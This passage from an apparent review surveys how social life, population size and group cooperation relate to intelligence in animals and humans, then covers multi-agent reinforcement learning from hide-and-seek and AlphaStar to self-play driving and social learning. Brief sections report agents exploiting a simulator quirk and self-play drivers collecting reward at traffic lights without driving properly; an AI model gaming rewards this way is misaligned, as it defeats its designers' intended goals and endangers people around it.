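Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that predators push primates into larger groups, that living in larger groups requires a larger brain, and that a diet with more fruit supplies the energy for it. He would therefore expect the correlation between fruit and brain size that his opponents cite. The two camps now disagree less about the correlations than about which change drove the other, and comparisons among living species are poorly suited to settle that.

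Brain size is in any case only a rough measure of intelligence. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025), a review, describes a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species on tasks that required them to hold back an obvious but wrong move. Species with more varied diets did better, regardless of group size. A smaller comparison supports a link between sociability and intelligence. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (2016), Forss, Willems and colleagues gave problems to zoo orangutans of two closely related species kept in similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, whose species is more sociable in the wild, did better than the Bornean ones. But the two species differ in many other ways, so sociability may not explain the result.

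A large brain does not always need a social explanation, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reports for the group that includes octopuses and squid. For primates, the evidence supports social life as one of several pressures towards larger brains, but does not establish that it was the main one.

### What young children do better than apes

Comparing what individuals can do tests the origin claim more directly. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young for school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following a gesture or working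 out what somebody was trying to do.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct, and the orang-utans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74% and both ape species around 35%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have scored highest on both kinds of task. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores yielded no general factor, meaning no single ability that made an individual good or bad at everything. Michael Tomasello, who worked on the experiment, interprets the results as evidence against the idea that humans differ from apes by having more "cerebral horsepower".

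The result supports Herrmann and colleagues' cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans are born to develop, very early, special skills for learning from and with other people, and that they use these skills to acquire their other cognitive skills. A toddler is no better than a chimpanzee at judging quantities, but ten years later she can do long division because other people invented it and somebody taught it to her.

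The experiment supports the first half of that story better than the second, because it tested each child at one age instead of following the children as they learned. The comparison was also uneven. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) notes that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Equal scores on the physical tasks therefore do not mean that the two species have equal physical intelligence as adults. The experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

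Later uses of the battery also suggest that it may be too coarse to detect some real differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. The ravens did too. The children's similar score to the apes on the physical tasks is therefore weaker evidence than their large lead on the social ones.

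### The collective brain

If individuals acquire most of their skills from other people, the number of other people ought to matter. Joseph Henrich worked out how in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Imagine a population of $N$ people who all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, for example the best maker of fishing spears. Copying is difficult, so a typical copy falls short of the original by an amount $\alpha$. Copies also vary, by an amount that depends on $\beta$, and occasionally somebody's mistake or bright idea produces a better spear. With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich used, the expected change in skill from one generation to the next is

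$$\Delta z=-\alpha+\beta(\gamma+\ln N)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. The term $-\alpha$ is the loss from imperfect copying. The other term is the gain from having $N$ people try, since the best of many attempts is better than the best of a few. Skill holds steady when the two cancel, which happens at a critical population size of

$$N^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-\gamma}$$

For a craft with $\alpha=8\beta$, the critical size is about 1,700 people, and for a harder one with $\alpha=9\beta$, it is about 4,600. Below that size, the craft deteriorates over generations even though no individual has become less able.

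Contact between people matters as well as their number. Two thousand people who share what they know can sustain the easier craft. If the sea rises and divides them between two islands, with a thousand people on each, both groups will slowly lose the craft.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which the rising sea cut off from Australia around 10,000 years ago. The early inhabitants made bone tools and ate fish. Their descendants gave up both, and when Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Henrich argues that the island held too few people to keep the harder skills going. Archaeologists have long disagreed over whether he is right or the Tasmanians gave up these practices because they had found a better way to live.

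*Innovation in the Collective Brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extends the idea, arguing that new technology comes less from exceptional individuals than from networks of people who copy one another, make lucky mistakes and combine ideas that arose separately. Such a network should be more inventive when more people are in contact, when they copy more accurately, and when they try more varied things. This is a version of the group claim, since a craft may depend on so much accumulated knowledge that nobody could have invented it alone. Humphrey had suspected, conversely, that the chimpanzees at Gombe, with their superior technology, had less need to be individually inventive than the neighbouring baboons.

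In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), 366 men played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a harder but more valuable fishing net, then tried to make their own while learning from others in their group. Larger groups were less likely to let the designs deteriorate, more likely to improve them and more likely to keep both in use.

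This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but its players could see who was doing well, which Henrich's model requires. If each child copied only its own parent, the average change per generation would be $-\alpha+\beta\gamma$. This doesn't depend on the population size $N$, so a large population would do no better than a small one.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make this objection in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*. They argue that the models link population size to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic records do not fit the prediction. Among recent hunter-gatherers, the closest comparison for most of prehistory, population size mostly does not predict how elaborate their tools are.

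Some evidence from farming and fishing societies does favour Henrich. *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) counted the kinds of tools that ten island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship between population and tools is loose, though. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

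Henrich and other defenders replied to Vaesen and colleagues that the theory concerns how many people exchange knowledge, which a head count may measure badly. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on the distant past, because archaeologists can barely estimate how many people lived in a region, let alone who learned from whom. The collective brain is well supported as a mechanism and in the laboratory, but it remains unproven as an explanation of particular events in prehistory.

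### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

It is easier to give a test to a team of three than to experiment on a whole society. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern with a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups.

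In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. The researchers then looked at the correlations between tasks. If $k$ tasks all correlate with one another at $r$, the share of the total variation that one common factor can account for is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would account for 20% of the variance in groups' scores, or somewhat more by chance in a small sample. If the tasks correlated at 0.28, it would account for 42%. Woolley and colleagues found 43%, while the next factor accounted for only 18%. They called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. A group's *c* also predicted how well it later played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average intelligence and the intelligence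 of the cleverest member were much weaker predictors, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.27 that could have been due to chance.

A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, found a similar factor. Across the two studies, groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if they contained more women, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction were poor predictors of *c*. The eyes test had a correlation of only 0.26 with *c*, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in *c* between groups, so it would be an unreliable way to pick a team.

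Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that the factor existed. They re-examined six samples and concluded that a general factor explained little of how groups performed on most tasks. They also used simulations to show that the correlations could arise artificially if a few groups hardly tried. Those groups would do badly on everything, which would make all the tasks appear to measure something in common.

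In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) accepted that groups differ in intelligence but disputed the reason, attributing the differences mainly to the intelligence of the members. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence. Neither the number of women nor the evenness of turn-taking had the predicted effect.

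The largest analysis so far favours Woolley's position. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, which predicted performance on tasks not used to measure it. How members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The proportion of women was again a predictor, through skill at reading other people. The size of the sample makes it hard to dismiss the factor as an accident of a few small studies. But Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone took part in this analysis, so it is not independent confirmation, and the importance of individual ability is still disputed.

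A common factor means that a group that does well on one task tends to do well on others. This could be true even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone, so a common factor would not by itself establish the group claim. Establishing it requires comparing groups directly with their members.

### Wholes that gain and parts that lose

In *Groups Have a Larger Cognitive Capacity than Individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) compared how whole ant colonies and single ants choose a new nest. A colony sends out scouts to inspect the available sites, then moves into one. A lone ant made worse decisions when it had many sites to compare, because it had to inspect many of them itself. The additional sites impaired colonies' decisions much less. Each ant in a colony visited only a few sites, and the colony combined their assessments. No ant carried out the full comparison,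 so the ability to make it reliably belonged to the colony.

Ant colonies arose through one of the major evolutionary transitions, a concept that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry put into its standard form in the 1990s. In these transitions, separate units merge into a whole and can then reproduce or survive only as parts of it, and natural selection can act on the whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, free-living bacteria became parts of complex cells, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Each time, new ways of passing information among the parts helped the whole act as one. For example, ants lay scent trails, and honeybees dance to direct one another to food.

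Parts tend to become simpler in transitions well beyond insects, which makes these transitions awkward for the origin claim. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now depend on genes in the cell's nucleus. Cells in an animal's organs cannot survive alone. Among social mammals, groups of close relatives that divide work and suppress breeding in some members show less aggression, fewer coalitions and smaller brains. González-Forero and Gardner mention the naked mole rat, which has the most specialised cooperative breeding of all mole rats and the smallest brain for its body size.

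There are at least two reasons for this. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a part that can rely on its partners' skill saves energy by being less skilled itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that a capable part is a danger to the whole. A cancer cell benefits at the body's expense when it finds a new way to multiply, and a worker bee benefits at its colony's expense when it lays its own eggs. Bodies and colonies spend resources suppressing such behavior.

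The primates in Humphrey's account live under quite different conditions. They need their companions but also compete with them, and each has its own offspring to favour. If social life does make individuals more intelligent, this mixture of dependence and rivalry is the most likely cause, since group members whose interests fully coincide have little reason to outwit one another.

People have kept their separate interests and general abilities, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues raise the possibility that humans, like their livestock, have undergone some domestication. Domesticated mammals tend to be friendlier than their wild ancestors, stay juvenile for longer and have smaller brains, and some researchers see signs of the same changes in humans.

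## What have artificial agents learned by competing with one another?

Computer scientists can set agents that know nothing against one another and record everything they learn, whereas biologists can only reconstruct, long afterwards, how rivalry shaped a species. The best-known experiments with such agents date from 2018 and 2019 and are still the main evidence for the data claim.

### Hide-and-seek

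*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, describes a simulated game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The playing area contains walls, rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, arranged differently in each game. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in front of them unless a wall or box blocks the view.

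A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, each hider receives 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite score. Agents also lose 10 points for straying far outside the playing area. They get no points for touching a box or a ramp.

All the agents used the same policy, which improved through reinforcement learning as they played. Six strategies appeared in turn.

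| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| The start | Seekers chase and hiders run away. |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter. |
| About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. |
| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. |
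| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build. |

The seekers could ride a box because a quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box in its grip moved with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the contest and were surprised when it went on.

This is among the clearest autocurricula on record. Hiders had no reason to lock up ramps until seekers started using them, and seekers had a reason to ride boxes only once the ramps were out of reach. The players also didn't cycle back to earlier strategies, as they would in rock-paper-scissors. But the sequence ended, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game has a bounded set of strategies and that the agents would probably not get past the sixth.

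Competition gave the agents reasons to change strategy, but the sequence also depended on varied rooms and a great deal of computing, both supplied by the researchers. When they varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the six strategies appeared. Runs that learned from a quarter of the usual amount of experience at each update never reached the ramp defence.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether a lone agent would discover the same tools through curiosity, by replacing the hide-and-seek reward with one for reaching unfamiliar states. When only the boxes' positions counted in judging whether a state was unfamiliar, the agent pushed boxes around a lot. When their rotation and speed counted too, it moved them much less, presumably because it could reach new states more easily in other ways. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a curious agent still needs this kind of guidance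 from its designer about what to explore. The hiders and seekers didn't need it, although playing a hiding game in a room full of objects to hide behind strongly encouraged them to use those objects.

The researchers then gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than both curious agents and beginners at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone behind a wall. Although they had already built shelters in millions of games, they learned the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, slightly more slowly than beginners and ended up no better at it.

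Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be reusable. Whatever the reason, the mixed results qualify the data claim, because rivals can keep giving an agent new things to learn without making it much better at anything else. The hide-and-seek agents would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, which is based on success across many environments.

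### Too many clams

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) tested more directly whether rivals can free an agent that is stuck with a poor strategy. In its game, each agent is a young clam that can swim until it chooses to settle. It then grows a shell, filters food from the water and can never move again. A clam that settles at once gets a modest reward for the rest of the 250 steps. Rich patches of food lie more than ten steps away, out of view. Every step of swimming uses up a little food, so a lone learner soon discovers that it gets more food by settling earlier, and never finds the patches.

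When many clams share the same water, settling immediately stops working, because clams filter no food when their shells touch. The clams spread out to avoid one another, and some of them come across the patches.

The "Malthusian" part, after the economist Thomas Malthus, is a rule that makes success lead to crowding. The algorithm spreads the members of a species, which all share one policy, over many copies of the game called islands. Their total number stays fixed. If $\mu_i$ is the share of the species on island $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its average reward there, the algorithm adjusts the shares to increase

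$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(\phi_i-\eta\log\mu_i)$$

where a larger $\eta$ keeps the species more evenly spread. If the rewards never changed, the shares would settle in proportion to $e^{\phi_i/\eta}$. With $\eta=1.5$, the value in the clam experiment, an island that paid 3 points more than another would end up with about seven times as many clams. But the rewards fall as clams gather on a good island and their shells begin to touch.

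The researchers then tested clams individually, without rivals. Clams that had learned in these crowds of changing size swam straight to a food patch. Clams that had learned alone never did, and clams with an added curiosity bonus found a patch only occasionally. Clams from crowds with a fixed size of 32 also learned to find the food, though apparently less reliably, and later went back to settling immediately. Most of the benefit therefore came from having rivals at all, and the changing numbers seem to have made it last.

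This is good evidence that other learners can get an individual unstuck, and the finished skill belonged to the individual. But the design of the game helped. Crowding drives clams outwards, where the richest patch of food happened to be. If that patch had been in the middle, crowding would have driven them away from it.

A second game rewarded specialisation. Agents ate two kinds of shrub, each of which slowed the other's growth, so eating one kind helped the agents that ate the other. Agents earned more by sticking to one kind. Populations of four species earned more, in total and per agent, than a population with a single shared policy. Leibo and colleagues explain that a single policy has to contain both specialities and a way of choosing between them, while separate species can each gradually specialise in one.

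### Thirty players instead of one

In self-play with a single policy, no player learns to exploit a blind spot that all of them share. More varied opponents can reduce this weakness. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained 30 different agents together to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Every game took place on a new map. The agents received only the screen image and the points on the scoreboard, and teammates could not send each other messages.

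For each training game, the system usually picked teammates and opponents with similar Elo ratings, to keep the match close to even. A win or loss is poor guidance for an agent that has taken thousands of actions. Each agent therefore learned to maximise its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag, while a slower evolutionary process replaced weak agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. Internal rewards that led to more wins became more common in the population. Simpler agents that learned only from wins and losses made no progress, and those with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below strong human players.

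In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, a pair of the trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people experienced in such games. Two professional games testers then practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours. Even at the end, they won only a quarter of their games.

The agents had some physical advantages. They reacted to a newly visible opponent in about 258 milliseconds and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48% for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people. It is harder to tell how much the population itself contributed, because the simpler agents also lacked the new kind of memory and the network that worked on two timescales.

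Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but later stopped. They defended their own base most often towards the end. They also learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic familiar to human players.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, had been enough for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that a StarCraft agent trained this way may keep beating its latest copy while forgetting how to beat older ones. Playing against an even mixture of all past versions did not produce strong agents either.

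In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) organised the agents into a league with three roles. The league had agents for each of the game's three races, the armies a player can choose from. During training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as "past players", creating almost 900 in 44 days.

| Role | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
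|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past exploiters and forgotten versions of main agents (15%) | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them if it is losing badly | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

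DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by concentrating on the player's flaws, even if this makes the friends worse against everyone else. The main agents never start again, but a main exploiter goes back to its starting point once it has beaten all three of them in more than 70% of games or has run out of time. It then looks for another weakness.

When an agent plays against past players, the league chooses among them by how hard they are to beat. If $x_B$ is the agent's chance of beating opponent $B$, the probability of choosing $B$ is

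$$P(B)=\frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates. The exponent $p$, which the paper leaves open, controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take $p=2$ and three opponents whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. With $p=1$, the figures would be 7%, 33% and 60%. An opponent that the agent always beats never comes up.

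A struggling agent would learn little from repeatedly losing to the hardest opponents, so the league uses the weight $x(1-x)$ for such agents. This weight favours even matches, consistent with the Elo formula, and gives the same three opponents 21%, 58% and 21%.

AlphaStar reached the top Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. To find out what the league contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one race on one map. A league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the paper's rating formula, a player with the full gain would win about two of every three games against a player without it. An agent trained only by self-play had a rating of 1,519, almost as high as that of an agent that also trained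 against past players. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

Human games made a much bigger difference. Every AlphaStar agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and this imitation alone produced an agent that played better than 84% of ranked players. Further training penalised agents for moving too far from human play and rewarded some of them for following human opening plans. In the small experiments, which used main agents only, an agent with no human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. DeepMind explains that an agent has up to $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and would have almost no chance of finding a good strategy by chance on its own.

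AlphaStar is strong evidence that a varied population improves on what its members already know. Because the league inherited its basic strategies from human players, it is poor evidence that competition can supply such knowledge in the first place. AlphaStar's ratings also came from anonymous games, in which opponents could not study it over many matches. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player who had lost to an earlier version, said he could still spot weaknesses.

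Later researchers kept the league and tried to improve the exploiters. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a particular goal and trains agents to adapt during the game to what their opponent is doing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent, as league training does, greatly increases the computing needed.

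### Fewer ways to play well

The spinning top described by Czarnecki and colleagues helps to explain why AlphaStar needed both a league and human data. A beginner is in the wide part of the top, where a huge number of styles beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a ten-minute game of StarCraft has a cycle of at least $2^{36000}$ strategies, which is more than any league could contain. Agents that start by imitating good players begin higher up, where there are fewer styles to cover.

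To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues look for a mixture of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average. The strategies in that mixture form the top layer. The researchers then remove that layer and repeat the process with the remaining strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves belong to one layer. A fourth move that lost to the other three would form a second layer by itself. The number of strategies in a layer measures the variety of play at that level of skill.

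They applied this to about a thousand computer players in each of several games, such as noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, and to AlphaStar's league. The layers were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games between people recorded on two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games between people of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

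Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, a new strategy that could beat the current population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the population reached the best strategy in almost every case and stayed there. This is useful for producing a strong player, but it limits the data claim, because a population large enough to avoid cycling also stops learning once it reaches the best strategy.

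The limit does not apply to every two-player zero-sum game. In Blotto, each player secretly divides an army among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Better players have to mix more strategies, so variety grows with skill. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the narrow tip is typical of games that people enjoy, where practice should help and the best player should usually win. The evidence also comes only from samples of strategies. Even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ strategies, so nobody has measured the tip of full-sized Go or StarCraft directly. Still, the agreement between small games, AlphaStar's league and human records makes it unlikely that contests of this kind could keep producing novelty forever.

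### Learning to drive in traffic

Traffic is not zero-sum. Two drivers who reach a junction together compete to go first, but both lose if they crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built Gigaflow, a simulator in which agents learn to drive among copies of themselves. It generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, which took less than ten days according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026).

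The resulting policy set new records on three driving benchmarks without having trained on them or on any human driving data, even though one of the tests placed it among recorded human drivers. As a demonstration of learning from interaction alone, this is more impressive than AlphaStar, which needed people to get started. Driving is probably also an easier case, since a car has far fewer possible actions than a StarCraft player, and an agent can start making progress without first discovering a long plan.

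Engineers supplied most of the variety in Gigaflow. *SHRED* (2026) points out that cars, cyclists and pedestrians all shared one policy and the same physics, and differed mainly in the settings fed into the policy. The newer system gives each type of road user its own way of moving, rewards and goals.

Others have found the result hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train a policy in the same way for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The agents crossed junctions without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane. But they scored below Gigaflow on the benchmarks, ignored stop signs and found ways to collect reward at traffic lights without driving properly. They also relied too much on other cars to make room for them, which is a natural habit to learn from driving among copies of oneself but is dangerous around unfamiliar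 drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about self-play driving in general, that a policy can earn high rewards while behaving in ways that people cannot anticipate.

A little human data reduces the problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving raised the score of agents trained on 100 maps from about 0.6 to about 0.7. Adding three hours helped less.

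The number of maps mattered far more. Without any human recordings, agents trained on 10 maps scored about 0.3 and caused a collision in more than 40% of tests. With 1,000 maps, they scored about 0.85, and with 50,000 they scored about 0.9 and caused collisions in fewer than 5%. In every case the agents trained alongside other learners. Other drivers create problems of timing and right of way, but they can't create new road layouts, such as roundabouts, so people still have to supply the maps. This is the problem problem again in a milder form, since maps are much easier to collect than tasks are to make by hand.

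*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a driving policy to an unfamiliar city. The policy practises against itself on the city's map, with no recordings of local drivers. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* automates the choice of what to practise by repeatedly selecting traffic scenes according to how much the agent could still improve on them, how often it succeeds and how realistic they are. The other drivers in each scene respond to the learner, while a separate program chooses the next scene.

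## Can artificial agents learn from one another and build on it?

The hide-and-seek agents all shared one policy, so none had to learn a trick by watching another. People learn most of their skills from others through observation or teaching, which is called social learning. If artificial agents could do the same, each new agent could start where an earlier one had finished.

### Why an expert in plain view may teach nothing

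Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learners rarely do this. In their example, a novice must pick up a key, pass through a door and reach a goal, and it receives a reward only at the goal. An expert opens the door in front of it. A common method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, changes the novice's policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction

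$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R_t$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings of the novice's network, $s_t$ for what it observes at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action it takes, and $R_t$ for the reward it collects afterwards. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If the novice never reaches the goal, every $R_t$ is zero, so the sum is zero and the policy stays the same whatever the expert did. Q-learning has a similar weakness. After enough unrewarded attempts, every entry in its table is close to zero, and an open door is worth no more than a closed one.

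To fix this, the researchers gave the novice's network a second task, predicting what the novice would observe next. When the expert does something unexpected, the prediction is wrong, and correcting the error changes the network even without a reward. To predict well, the network has to represent what the expert is likely to do. The novice doesn't have to copy the expert, though, and it can learn to ignore an unhelpful one.

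They tested this in Goal Cycle, a small grid with three identical-looking goals that agents must visit repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent gets 1 point for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal in the right order, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. A blind guess between the other two goals therefore loses a quarter of a point on average. An agent that has not learned to remember which guesses were right does best to stop after one goal. Every agent that trained alone did this, as did agents that trained beside experts without the prediction task. Most agents that trained with both the experts and the prediction task ended up scoring higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties, then followed it once it had found the order.

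Ndousse and colleagues designed the game to favour watching other agents. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards, so others could see which ones were worth following. When wrong guesses carried no penalty, agents did not learn to rely on experts.

The social learners then entered three new settings with new experts, without further training. One setting had four goals. The other two, a set of four rooms and a maze, each had a single goal behind walls. The social learners did better than agents that had trained alone and agents trained to imitate recorded expert moves. The original three-goal experts did badly with four goals, repeatedly visiting them in the wrong order. The social learners had learned to use whichever expert was present, and this ability transferred better than the experts' own skill.

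Training with experts also made the agents dependent on them. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent that always trained with experts had largely stopped exploring when left alone. The researchers then removed the experts from three quarters of its training episodes. The agent learned to manage without them and did better on its own than agents that had always trained alone.

### Remembering after the expert leaves

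Following an expert is of limited use if the follower can't continue once the expert leaves. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained an agent to watch a demonstration and keep using it afterwards. Their game, GoalCycle3D, also has a hidden order of goals, but it takes place in a three-dimensional landscape with hills and obstacles. The computer generates a new landscape for each task. The researchers added five ingredients to ordinary reinforcement learning and removed each in turn.

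| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Carries information from one moment to the next | The agent scores nothing |
| Expert | A scripted player demonstrates the right order | The agent learns to avoid the goals |
| Attention loss | An extra training task makes the agent predict where the expert is | The agent treats the expert as background noise and scores nothing |
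| Expert dropout | The expert disappears and reappears during an episode | The agent follows but does not remember |
| Automatic domain randomisation | The range of worlds grows harder as the agent improves | The agent learns poorly in complex worlds |

They measured cultural transmission by comparing the agent's scores in three conditions:

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

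Here $E$ is the expert's score. The agent scores $A_{\text{full}}$ when the expert stays for the whole episode, $A_{\text{half}}$ when it leaves halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ when it never appears. An agent that ignores the expert gets the same score in all three cases, so its $CT$ is 0. An agent that scores 0 alone but follows perfectly matches the expert in the full episode and earns half as much when the expert leaves halfway, so its $CT$ is $0.5+0.25=0.75$. If it also remembers the whole route, its $CT$ is 1.

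In a small, empty world, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then approached 1 as the agent learned to remember. The measure then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experimenting and no longer needed the expert. Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment this way, so imitation seems to have been a step towards independence. Making the worlds steadily harder kept the agent from becoming independent, because the expert remained useful.

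In the recall test, the expert was present for the first of ten equal periods and absent for the other nine. The agent kept scoring well for several of those nine, although its training episodes had lasted only two periods. An agent that had always had an expert during training failed as soon as the expert left. In each world, going around the goals in either direction earned the same reward, and the expert demonstrated only one direction. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went the expert's way, which is strong evidence that it was using the demonstration. The agent could also learn from a human player, though the researchers tested only one, a member of their own team.

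When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent kept repeating it after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this flaw to training with near-perfect experts and suggest including bad ones. Random movement was less of a problem than a consistent mistake. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent could still work out and remember the right route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was random.

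The earlier version also gives a condition for social learning to arise. If an agent can see everything relevant about its world, keeps a separate table entry for every state, and receives a reward that the expert's behaviour does not affect, watching the expert gives it no new information. Reinforcement learning therefore does not reward it for paying attention to the expert. Experts become useful when the agent cannot see everything relevant or the world is too complicated for such a table.

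### Do later generations get further?

In GoalCycle3D, programmers supplied the expert's knowledge, and it passed only once, from expert to agent. For culture to accumulate, a learner must improve on what it copied and pass the improvement on. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) set a demanding test for this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. The last agent in a chain of $G$ generations, each learning for a time $T$, must do better than a single agent that has learned alone for $G\times T$.

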